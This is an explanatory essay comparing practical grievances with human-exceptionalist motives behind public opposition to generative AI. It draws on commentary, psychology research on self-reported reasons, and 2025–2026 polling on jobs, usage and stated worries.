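# Why people oppose generative AI: practical grievances compared with human exceptionalism

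## The two explanations and how they can be told apart

Generative AI is a family of computer systems that produce text, images, music, video or code on request. Most people first encountered it after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its use has grown very quickly since then, and so has dislike of it. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, negative views of AI in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. More than 70% of Americans, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, now think AI is advancing too quickly. In 2026 a graduation crowd booed Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, for calling AI the next Industrial Revolution. Opinion is warmer worldwide, where the share of people who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. These polls all covered AI in general, which also includes self-driving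 cars and medical software, so they measure hostility to generative AI only roughly.

Observers disagree about why people oppose generative AI. One explanation is that people object for the practical reasons they give: companies used copyrighted work without consent, low-quality content is everywhere, data centers use a great deal of energy, prices are rising and jobs are disappearing. The other is that these complaints stem from human exceptionalism, a deeper belief that some things belong to humans alone. Paying artists, protecting jobs and cleaning up the power supply should win over many critics if the practical explanation is right, but will make little difference if the other is, because critics will find new complaints when the old ones no longer apply.

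### The practical account

The economist Paul Krugman's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* (2026) sets out the practical explanation in full. He first blames AI companies for making people afraid. A year earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks AI executives made such forecasts partly to dazzle investors and partly to scare other businesses into adopting AI, and that the public took them seriously. His second reason is that people are forced to use AI. Employers require it of their staff, and Google, he complains, has replaced its search engine with AI and offers no way to opt out. Data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, also make its downsides visible to people who live nearby. Technology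 companies had already lost the public's trust before ChatGPT appeared, in part through what Krugman calls "enshittification", slang for the way online products get worse as their owners squeeze more money out of users. Finally, he points to the "tech oligarchs", the very rich men whom the public associates with AI and expects it to make richer.

Krugman also points out that Americans welcomed earlier technologies. Pew Research Center surveys found them extremely positive about computers in 1999. In 2015, when social media was still fairly new, 71% thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% thought the effect was negative. A general fear of novelty therefore seems a poor explanation for opposition to AI. The comparison is weaker evidence against the human-exceptionalism account, because the early web and social media carried people's writing but didn't produce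 it, so someone who believes that writing belongs to humans had no reason to object to them.

Other commentators share Krugman's general approach but disagree on the details. In *5 posts tagged “ai-backlash”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reproduces a statement from August 2026 in which Amodei denies that warnings by AI leaders are the main cause. Amodei blames a decades-old crisis of trust, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Amodei has an obvious interest in playing down the warnings, several of which were his own, though Krugman also includes lost trust in his list. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, similarly argues in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that disruption has winners and losers, and that after the last 20 years of technology many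 Americans doubt they will be among the winners.

The view of Nilay Patel, a technology journalist, is harder to assign to either explanation. In an April 2026 essay that Willison excerpts, Patel writes that people hate AI because it "flattens them". He argues that the software industry sees the world as information to model and automate, but much of human experience does not fit into a database. This could be read as a complaint about products nobody wanted, or as a claim about what human beings are, which would be closer to human exceptionalism.

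### The human-exceptionalism account

Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans have a special status or capacities, such as real creativity, that machines cannot or should not share. Few ordinary critics of generative AI say they hold this belief. Most of the people who attribute it to them think the critics are mistaken.

The economist Robin Hanson argued early on, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), that fear of AI is probably partly prejudice, since "some recoil from the very idea of a metal mind". He compares it to "othering", which means singling out a group for suspicion, exclusion or hostility because its members seem dangerously different. He attributes the rest to fear of change, which grows where people know little about what future AIs will be like.

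Hanson considers what would happen if the usual grounds for fear disappeared. He imagines AIs slowly accumulating wealth until humans, though still comfortable, no longer run civilization. He observes that many critics find this outcome unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position fairly, under the same rules that now decide which humans run things. He also expects that engineers will one day build "ems", emulations of human brains that run on artificial hardware. Like AIs, ems could be cheaper and more productive than ordinary workers. Yet Hanson thinks the prospect of ems would undercut many fears about AI, at least for people who, like him, see ems as far more human. If he is right, people object partly to the kind of being they would compete with, and not only to the competition itself.

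Hanson aimed these thought experiments at the signatories of a 2023 petition for a six-month halt to AI research and at the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. An illustrator angry about a lost commission has little in common with them, so applying Hanson's diagnosis to opponents of generative AI requires a further argument.

*Against AI Exceptionalism* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2026), an essay whose author note names the AI model ChatGPT 5.4, makes such an argument about writing. It argues that critics of AI-assisted writing ask what kind of being produced a sentence before they ask whether the sentence is any good. The essay traces this habit to a Romantic ideal of authorship, in which a text matters because a particular person struggled to produce it. It counters that ideal with the fact that writers have always relied on editors, teachers, earlier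 books and a language they did not invent. The essay quotes no critic by name, so it is hard to judge how many people hold the view it attacks. It also switches between attributing the criticism to a sincere belief that literature is contact between minds, which is a form of human exceptionalism, and to a wish to keep the prestige of "having done it the hard way", which is closer to self-interest.

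*Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, by Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University's Mind and Morality Lab, explains opposition to AI by self-interest, which fits neither account. The paper examines three popular arguments: that chatbots are unreliable, that they ruin the environment, and that companies built them by theft. It finds all three weaker than critics suppose and blames motivated reasoning, the habit of favoring whatever supports a conclusion one already wants. It argues that AI threatens the income and standing of writers, artists and academics, who therefore feel a strong need to condemn it. In its account, others in the same circles then repeat the arguments because opposing AI has become a sign of moral seriousness. On this view too, the stated reasons hide another motive, but that motive is to protect a threatened livelihood. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht also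 claims that critics rationalize, though he thinks they are rationalizing a gut intuition. Kumar and colleagues concede that a suspect motive does not refute an argument. Their case for the motive rests mainly on the incentives critics face, and they report no measurements of what critics think.

Some people openly defend human uniqueness. In *Words, words, words*, the literary scholar Martin Puchner describes a "Creative Resistance" of writers who defend genuine human creativity against machines. His colleagues gleefully share bad AI output on social media, hoping to prove that AI cannot be creative. Pope Leo XIV (2026) went further in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, urging priests not to prepare homilies with AI because a true homily shares the faith and AI "will never be able to share the faith". His objection is that AI has no faith to share, so a model that wrote better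 sermons would not answer it.

Even the pope objects on both grounds. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, Leo XIV (2026) calls faces and voices sacred and warns that systems which simulate them encroach on human relationships. He also worries about deepfakes, biased models, the power of a handful of companies and the future of creative industries, and a secular critic could share nearly all of these concerns. He says explicitly that the task is to guide digital innovation, not to stop it. A person can therefore believe that machines must never do certain things and still welcome them for others.

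### Four kinds of objection

One person can hold several objections at once, so it is easier to sort the objections than to sort critics into two camps. We can do this by asking what would have to change for each objection to no longer apply.

A *practical objection* is an objection to a harm or cost that generative AI causes. For example, a family may object because a new data center raised their electricity bill, and lowering the bill would resolve their objection. A *rights-based objection* is that generative AI wrongs someone, whatever its benefits. A novelist who learns that a company trained a model on her books without asking can object even if her sales never fall. The company could have avoided her objection by getting her consent, but it can't resolve it by pointing to the model's benefits, even if they include a cure for cancer.

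An *ontological objection* is an objection to what AI is, or to a machine doing a thing at all. It would remain even if AI caused no harm and wronged no one, as the pope's objection to the machine-made homily would. An *objection from human decline* is the worry that using AI weakens people's skills, thinking or relationships. For example, the programmer Chad Whitacre gave up his career in 2026 because AI and doomscrolling turn him "into something I hate", as he wrote in a retirement letter that Willison quotes. After three long days with an AI coding tool, he had felt as if another "person" were sharing his inner monologue.

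The practical account covers practical and rights-based objections, and the human-exceptionalism account covers ontological ones. The worry about decline partly fits both. It looks practical because it concerns effects and evidence could in principle settle it. If people who used AI turned out to think more clearly than before, the objection would fail. But the usual remedies for practical complaints do not address it, and improving the product may make the problem worse, since people hand over more of their thinking to a tool that does it well. The loss may also seem grave only to someone who already believes that people ought to write, reason and console one another for themselves. In his talk to the clergy, Leo XIV compared the brain to a muscle that dies without use, just before he made the separate objection about sharing the faith. The comparison is not specific to AI and would apply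 equally to a priest who copied his sermons out of a book.

Researchers often can't tell from a person's words alone whether an objection to AI is a practical grievance or an expression of human exceptionalism. "AI art has no soul" may mean that the pictures look bad, that the machine depends on the work of real artists, or that only a person can make art.

### Three meanings of "the reason"

Part of the dispute is about the word "reason", which can mean at least three things when people ask why someone opposes AI.

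A person's reason for opposing generative AI can mean three things. It can be the reason the person *states*, which is what polls and interviews collect. It can also be whatever *predicts* opposition. If people who believe that only humans can create were much more likely to reject AI music than people who do not, that belief would predict opposition even if nobody mentioned it. It might not cause the opposition, however, because people who already dislike AI may adopt the belief afterwards. Finally, a reason can be something whose *removal* would reduce opposition. This is closest to what most people mean by a cause, but it is the hardest to test. Researchers cannot remove job losses from the world, so they usually have to ask people to imagine the change.

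Kumar and colleagues conclude that the worry about human art has nothing to do with theft. They ask the reader to imagine an image generator as capable as today's, but built with older programming methods and without training on artists' work. It could deplete the shared stock of human art just as much, and perhaps people should oppose it for that. The argument clearly separates the two complaints, but it doesn't show which of them motivates a given artist.

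The three meanings don't always match because people have limited insight into their own judgments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic statement of the problem. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied its influence when asked directly. People also credit influences that had no effect. Of the students who read a harrowing passage from a John Updike novel, 86% said that a description of a baby's messy crib had increased the passage's emotional impact. Other students read the passage without that description and reported the same impact.

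Another of their experiments is even closer to the dispute about AI. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both. Most of those who saw the cold version found these features irritating and insisted that the features had made them dislike him. In fact, their dislike of him had made the features irritating. Similarly, someone with a general aversion to AI could come to find its water use outrageous and sincerely believe that the water use had caused the aversion.

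Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people make these errors because they do not observe their own mental processes when they give reasons, and instead look for a plausible cause and report that. Their reports will be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and seems a plausible cause. A translator who lost half her clients to a chatbot is therefore probably right about why she resents it, but a person might miss the influence of a vague discomfort with talking machines.

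The paper acknowledges the limits of its studies. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. Psychologists have since argued about how far the results generalize and when people can report their reasons well.

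The results also don't favor either account of hostility to AI. If a person's stated reason is not the real one, the real one could be a belief in human uniqueness, but it could equally be a threat to their income or the opinions of their friends. Similarly, a painter who says that no machine can make art may really be worried about paying the rent.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose a researcher interviews 100 opponents of generative AI, and 60 name copyright as a reason. The researcher then offers those 60 a licensed model, trained only on works whose owners had agreed and been paid. Fifteen drop their opposition. Removing the copyright problem was enough to change their minds, but not the minds of the other 45 who had named it.

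The other 45 may care about copyright and still object to a licensed model for another practical reason, so their answer is not evidence that they object to the machine itself. One of them might be an illustrator who thinks that unlicensed training wronged her and who is also losing commissions to image generators. Either grievance alone would make her an opponent. When the researcher offers a licensed model, she still objects because of the commissions. If the researcher had instead offered to restore the commissions and left the training as it was, she would still have objected because of the copyright. Someone who removed one grievance at a time would see no effect from either and might dismiss both as pretexts, when together they account for all of her opposition. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes are present and each is sufficient by itself.

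The 45 could also include other kinds of people. Some may not believe that the license is genuine, which is likely enough if Amodei is right about the collapse of trust. Some may worry that their children will never learn to draw. Some may think that a machine should not make pictures, but the researcher cannot identify them from this one offer. To do that, the researcher would have to remove every harm and wrong that a person cares about at the same time, and convince the person that they were gone. Even four separate grievances can be present or absent in 16 combinations. Any opposition that remained could still come from the worry about human decline.

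A few of the 15 who changed their minds may still mildly dislike machine-made art, though not enough to oppose it for that reason alone. The researcher also never offered the licensed model to the 40 people who did not mention copyright, and some of them might have accepted it.

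## Polls with fixed answers: how many people object, and to what

Pollsters mostly ask closed questions, which have a fixed list of answers. These are good for measuring how many people dislike AI and whether that number is growing, but much worse for finding out why. Pollsters rarely have time to go through a person's grievances one by one and ask whether they would still object if each were resolved.

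Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. They found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected equal amounts of both and 13% were not sure. People were a little less negative about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Yet 49% said they use AI chatbots.

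### How much depends on the question

The number of critics depends on how the pollster asks. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and 55% chose harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey, run with Bentley University, that also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both. More than half did, and only 39% said AI does more harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania also offered a middle answer and got a similar result. Among the polls with a middle answer, Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) found the most negative views. It asked about feelings rather than predictions.

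| Pollster | Date (2026) and sample | Question | Negative | Mixed | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | February; 5,119 | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March; 1,330 | Effect on the US over a decade | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University | March; 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | – | 34% |
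| Gallup | May; 3,270 | More harm, more good or equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | June; 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Critics outnumber enthusiasts in every row. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reached the same conclusion after comparing five surveys for the website Our World in Data. Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. Volunteer polls can be badly wrong. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample, only 3% did. The gap between critics and enthusiasts is especially wide among people with strong feelings about AI. In an October survey by the polling company Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2%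 "extremely good".

All these questions were about AI in general, but many people probably had generative AI in mind. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people which type of AI they think of first, the most common answer was chatbots, at 29%. Images and videos were named by 7%, and generative AI or large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by 6%. Only 8% thought of robots and science fiction.

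Many people also want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Pew's February figures were 63% and 2%. The question does not separate the two accounts, since someone who wants regulators to catch up and someone who wants no AI at all would both naturally say "too fast."

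### Whether opposition is still growing

Polls show different trends. In Pew's annual surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In Gallup's polls, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Only YouGov's polling shows a steep recent climb, but YouGov surveys people who sign up for its panel, so its figures deserve less weight than Pew's or Gallup's. Overall, American opinion probably soured quickly when generative AI arrived and has not recovered.

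Young adults have changed their minds the most. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. They are now more negative than the country as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of them have said so.

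### Britain and the rest of the world

British opinion looks much like American opinion. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults. The share who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52%. In the 2026 survey, 42% deliberately limit their use of AI, including some who are positive about it, and 70% think avoiding AI altogether would be difficult or impossible.

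Privacy and security was the most common reason people gave for limiting their use. Only 29% chose it, although the college says people limit their use "largely" for this reason. The second most common reason, at 22%, was a preference for working the way they do now. That preference could come from habit, pride in a skill or a belief that people ought to do the work themselves, and the published figures don't separate these.

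People in most other countries are more favorable. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Americans are among the more pessimistic, with 35% calling AI's current effect on society negative and 10% calling it positive (Ipsos, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*). People in wealthy countries where many use AI daily tend to be more afraid of it, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

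The regional pattern doesn't fit simple versions of either account well. Latin America is heavily Catholic, and the Catholic Church teaches that humans have a special status. If that belief were enough to turn people against AI, we would expect less excitement there. But fear of losing jobs isn't enough either. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a separate Pew survey of 37 countries in which pessimism about jobs was common. Many people seem to expect AI to destroy jobs and to feel good about AI anyway. Countries differ in too many other ways, such as wealth and trust in government, for the comparison to settle much.

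### Jobs

Job loss is one of the most widespread fears about AI in the United States. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said that protecting workers should be a high priority for the government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries about losing his job to self-driving trucks that run around the clock. His fear is practical, but it has little to do with generative AI.

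Young people have become much more pessimistic about work. Among 18- to 29-year-olds in Gallup's survey, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026) reports that the share of young adults expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Polls differ on whether young people are more worried than older people. Quinnipiac found Gen Z, the generation born from 1997 to 2012, the most pessimistic about jobs, but CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

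**Layoffs that employers attribute to AI.** The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for November 2026 at 75,321. Employers attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same data. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which is 21% of all cuts in that period and about two-thirds of the 214,218 AI-related cuts the firm has counted since it began tracking them separately in 2023. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, who says that consumer-product makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI.

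These figures are still small beside the whole labor market, since the AI cuts announced in 2026 amount to roughly one American job in a thousand. Announced cuts of all kinds were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025. Associated Press' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4%, though employers cut jobs that month.

The count also relies on employers' own explanations. Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, say that mass disruption is not happening now and that "AI-washing", in which a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, may be more common. Employers have a motive to do this, since adopting AI sounds better to investors than falling sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) is also skeptical that labor data support what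 employers say. The monthly numbers vary too much to track the technology itself, as November's AI count was more than 16 times October's.

Most people who fear for jobs are making a forecast, since few have lost work to AI themselves. The fear can still be their real reason for objecting. People can reasonably oppose a harm before it happens, and employers keep announcing plans to replace workers with AI.

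If job loss drives opposition, the people whose jobs are most exposed should be the most hostile to AI. Polls on this are mixed. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which college graduates, half of whom regularly use AI tools, worried most about AI taking jobs. This fits the practical account, because graduates do much of the writing and analysis that chatbots can now do. But *Poll*, a report by the radio station AM 1460 The Answer, describes a different poll in which people with lower incomes and less education were more worried about being replaced. A better test would compare people by occupation, because a degree is a poor guide to whether a machine can do someone's job.

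Hostility to AI does not closely follow expectations of job losses across age groups either. In Gallup's survey, 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expect AI to reduce jobs, compared with 75% of young adults, yet hostility to AI is especially strong among the young. This may be because they have more working years to lose, but they may also have other objections. Stewart and Tanner cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 61% of adults under 30 said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively and 58% said it would harm their ability to form meaningful relationships. Both shares were roughly 20 points higher than among people over 65. These objections are about human decline, so more jobs would not resolve them.

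People's answers to polls about AI also partly reflect their politics, including which party is in power. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans feared job losses, though Democrats' jobs are unlikely to be that much more exposed. Gottfried and colleagues also asked how much confidence people have in the government to regulate AI. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence rose by 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

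### More use and better models, but no more approval

People have taken up generative AI quickly while remaining suspicious of it. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had *ever used* a chatbot and in 2026 whether they *ever use* one. The second question is narrower, so the real growth may be larger. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Across the six countries in Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), weekly use of generative AI nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 34%.

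Annenberg found that even among heavy users, more people expect AI's effect on the country to be negative (34%) than positive (23%). Non-users are more negative, at 46% to 11%, and light users are almost exactly as negative as non-users. Using AI may make people like it somewhat more, but it's just as possible that people who already liked AI became the heavy users.

These people may not be contradicting themselves, because someone can find a tool useful and still think the country would be better off without it. Of the chatbot users in Pew's survey, 61% said chatbots help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. The Reuters Institute found a similar split. Optimists about their own lives outnumbered pessimists in four of its six countries, while pessimists about society clearly led in three, including the United States. Some users also have little choice. Pew found that 38% of employed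 adults use chatbots for work, and Krugman's complaint about employers who require AI would apply to some of them.

The figures suggest that people don't object only because the products are poor. Generative AI improved a lot between 2023 and 2026, and the public noticed. Gallup asked in both years whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Yet the share who said AI does more harm than good hardly moved, from 40% to 39%. If poor products were the only reason for objecting, that share should have fallen further as people came to think better of the products.

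Quality clearly matters to some people, though. Americans still rate AI below humans on every task Gallup asked about in both years. In Pew's survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots said inaccurate information was a major reason. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 57% of Gen Z and millennials said generative AI has made content worse. Better models could add to that complaint by making it easier to fill the internet with mediocre text.

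Some practical objections grow stronger as AI improves, so the failure of the poor-products idea doesn't mean that human exceptionalism is the right explanation. A copywriter is more likely to lose her job to a chatbot that writes good advertisements than to one that writes terrible ones. Someone worried about losing her job and someone who thinks machines should never write at all could both dislike AI more as it improves, and they would give the same answer in a poll.

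### What the lists leave out

Most Americans say they expect or worry about almost any particular harm from AI that pollsters ask about. Pew found that 71% think AI will make their personal information less secure. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 73% are at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since one person can agree with every item, we can't determine from these results which concern matters most.

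A poll that makes people pick a single concern can rank only the concerns on its list. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose the risk of blackouts and 21% chose job loss. These results don't establish that Americans care more about electricity than about work, because they depend on which options the pollster included. Two of the options were about electricity, and without them, the 53% who chose either one would have had to pick something else. Pew also let people answer in their own words in 2025, partly because a fixed list can't record objections it leaves out.

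Polls most often leave out objections based on what a machine is. Pew's February questionnaire, as published, covers the effects of AI, the pace of development, data security, regulation and people's own use, but has no question about whether a machine should do a given thing at all. Pew gave people who don't use chatbots five possible reasons: they don't know how, they aren't interested, they don't trust the information, others might judge them, or they worry about their personal data. Someone who refuses to confide in a machine because it cannot care about her would probably have to choose "not interested". That was the most common answer, and 60% called it a major reason, but it could equally come from someone who has never needed a chatbot.

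The other polls have the same gap. Gallup asks whether AI performs a task better or worse than people, which is a question about quality. The priorities that AP-NORC reports include protecting workers, limiting environmental harm, promoting innovation and competing with China. The closest to human exceptionalism is keeping AI under human control, which about eight in ten people consider highly important, but a person can want that just for safety. Pollsters also have practical reasons to keep questions simple. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that Pew asks the public about high-level attitudes and that up to about a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions.

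Pew asked Americans how they would react to learning that AI had a part in each of seven things, such as a song, a painting or a political speech (Kennedy, 2025, *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*). Reactions to all seven were more negative than positive, though many people had no opinion either way. The Reuters Institute found that 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI with human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a human.

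Comfort rises steadily with the human share of the work. People who want a human author for its own sake would answer this way, as human exceptionalism predicts, but so would people who only want accurate news. The same respondents expected AI to make news less trustworthy and less transparent, and only a third thought that journalists routinely check what AI produces. To separate the two motives, a pollster would have to ask about AI news that respondents believed was as accurate as news written by people.

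## Reasons people give in their own words

Pollsters can find objections missing from their lists by asking open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words. Researchers then sort the answers into categories, a step they call coding. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on an international survey that asked people who study or build AI, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers. Topic-sorting software proved unhelpful, so one researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 categories. After discussing the draft, the team sorted all the answers into 51 categories, placing an answer in up to three if it raised several worries.

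Open-ended questions better show what people think of without prompting. When Pew Research Center asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election which issue had mattered most to them, 58% chose the economy from a list, but only 35% named it when there was no list. Similarly, when O'Donovan and colleagues gave AI researchers a list of possible harms, the use of data without consent was among the three most popular choices, as it had been in an earlier survey of the British public. But respondents seldom mentioned it in their own words. The closest common category in their answers was privacy, at 4%.

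Open-ended questions have drawbacks. People skip them more often than closed questions because picking an option is quicker than typing a reason, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. The results also depend on how researchers categorize the answers. One coder might file "AI is killing art" under jobs and another under creativity, which would change the published percentages even though the answers were the same.

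### Pew's survey of Americans

The best evidence of this kind about the general public comes from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), which reports a Pew survey of a random sample of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. In the survey, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked half the sample to explain their rating of the risks. Of the 1,515 people who explained why they saw high risks, 27% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned damage to accurate information, 17% loss of human control over AI and 11% malicious use.

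The detailed results from Pew Research Center (2025) include the smaller categories and the reasons given by 421 people who rated AI's benefits as low. An answer could count toward several categories.

| Main reason | Risks are high | Benefits are low |
|---|---|---|
| Erodes human abilities and connections (total) | 27% | 32% |
| – Makes people dependent or lazy, or think less | 22% | 27% |
| – Harms education, art or artists | 4% | 2% |
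| – Makes us less human | 3% | 3% |
| – Loss of social connection | 2% | 2% |
| – Hurts creativity | 1% | 3% |
| Less accurate information | 18% | 8% |
| Loss of human control | 17% | 7% |
| Scams, hacking and other bad uses | 11% | 7% |
| Job loss | 9% | 7% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | 11% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | 3% |
| Environment | 2% | 1% |
| Inequality | 2% | 1% |
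| General dislike, or AI is unnecessary | 1% | 9% |
| No answer | 16% | 22% |

The grievances at the center of the practical account are surprisingly rare in these answers. Only 9% of those who saw high risks mentioned jobs, and 2% mentioned the environment. Pew had no category for copyright, so it probably counted people who wrote about stolen artwork under education and art, or among the 6% whose answers it filed as "other". Few people gave Krugman's reasons either, since 2% said they distrust technology companies and 2% mentioned inequality. But open hostility to machines is also rare. 3% said AI makes us less human, and 1% said they simply dislike it or see no need for it.

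Pew's categories also mix different kinds of objection. Pew could have counted an illustrator who wrote that AI is taking artists' work among the 27% who fear the erosion of human abilities, although her objection is practical. This overlap doesn't change the ranking, because worries about dependence, laziness and thinking less make up 22% by themselves.

A bigger problem is that the questionnaire may have prompted some of these answers. In the published order, Pew asked for reasons after asking whether respondents could tell AI-made pictures and text from human work, how much control they had over AI in their lives, and how concerned they were that people's ability to do things on their own would get worse. These topics are very close to the three most common reasons. None of the earlier published questions mentioned jobs, copyright or energy. The ranking might have been different if Pew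 had asked for reasons first.

People report some worries more often when asked about them directly. Half of all adults in the same survey agreed that AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, but only 2% of those who saw high risks brought up the loss of social connection themselves.

### How other surveys rank the same worries

Two other organizations have used AI programs to interview people at length. YouGov interviewed 1,263 adults in the United Kingdom and 1,184 Americans during the same two weeks in April 2026. Its program asked people to imagine speaking to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, then asked up to 12 follow-up questions based on their replies. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 users of its chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries in December 2025. Claude both conducted and coded the interviews.

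| Worry | Pew, US | YouGov, UK | YouGov, US | Anthropic, Claude users | O'Donovan and colleagues, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence or weaker thinking | 22% | – | – | 16% | – |
| Job loss | 9% | 31% | 29% | 22% | 7% |
| Malicious use | 11% | 32% | – | 13% | 11% |
| Environment | 2% | 15% | 12% | 4% | – |
| Creative work or copyright | 4% | 10% | 12% or less | 4% | – |

A dash means there is no closely matching figure. The order of the worries matters more than the size of the numbers, because people raise more topics in a long interview than in a single written answer. YouGov also counted everyone who discussed a theme, including the few who were positive about it.

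Creative work and the environment rank near the bottom in every survey that reports them. They were the two least common themes in YouGov's American interviews, and creative work was the least common in Britain. Most people who are uneasy about AI evidently do not think first of artists or the environment, although both are prominent in arguments about image generators.

Jobs are harder to rank. They came second among Claude users' worries and were about as common a concern as malicious use in Britain, but they came behind four other concerns in Pew's survey. Timing may explain part of this difference, since Gallup found that more Americans expected job losses in 2026 than in 2025. It can't explain all of it, because jobs were already a prominent concern in 2021. NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022) puts "loss of human jobs" first among the reasons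 concerned people gave Pew that year, ahead of surveillance and a lack of human connection. Job loss was also the dominant fear in a poll of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. Pew's 9% therefore probably understates how much people worry about work.

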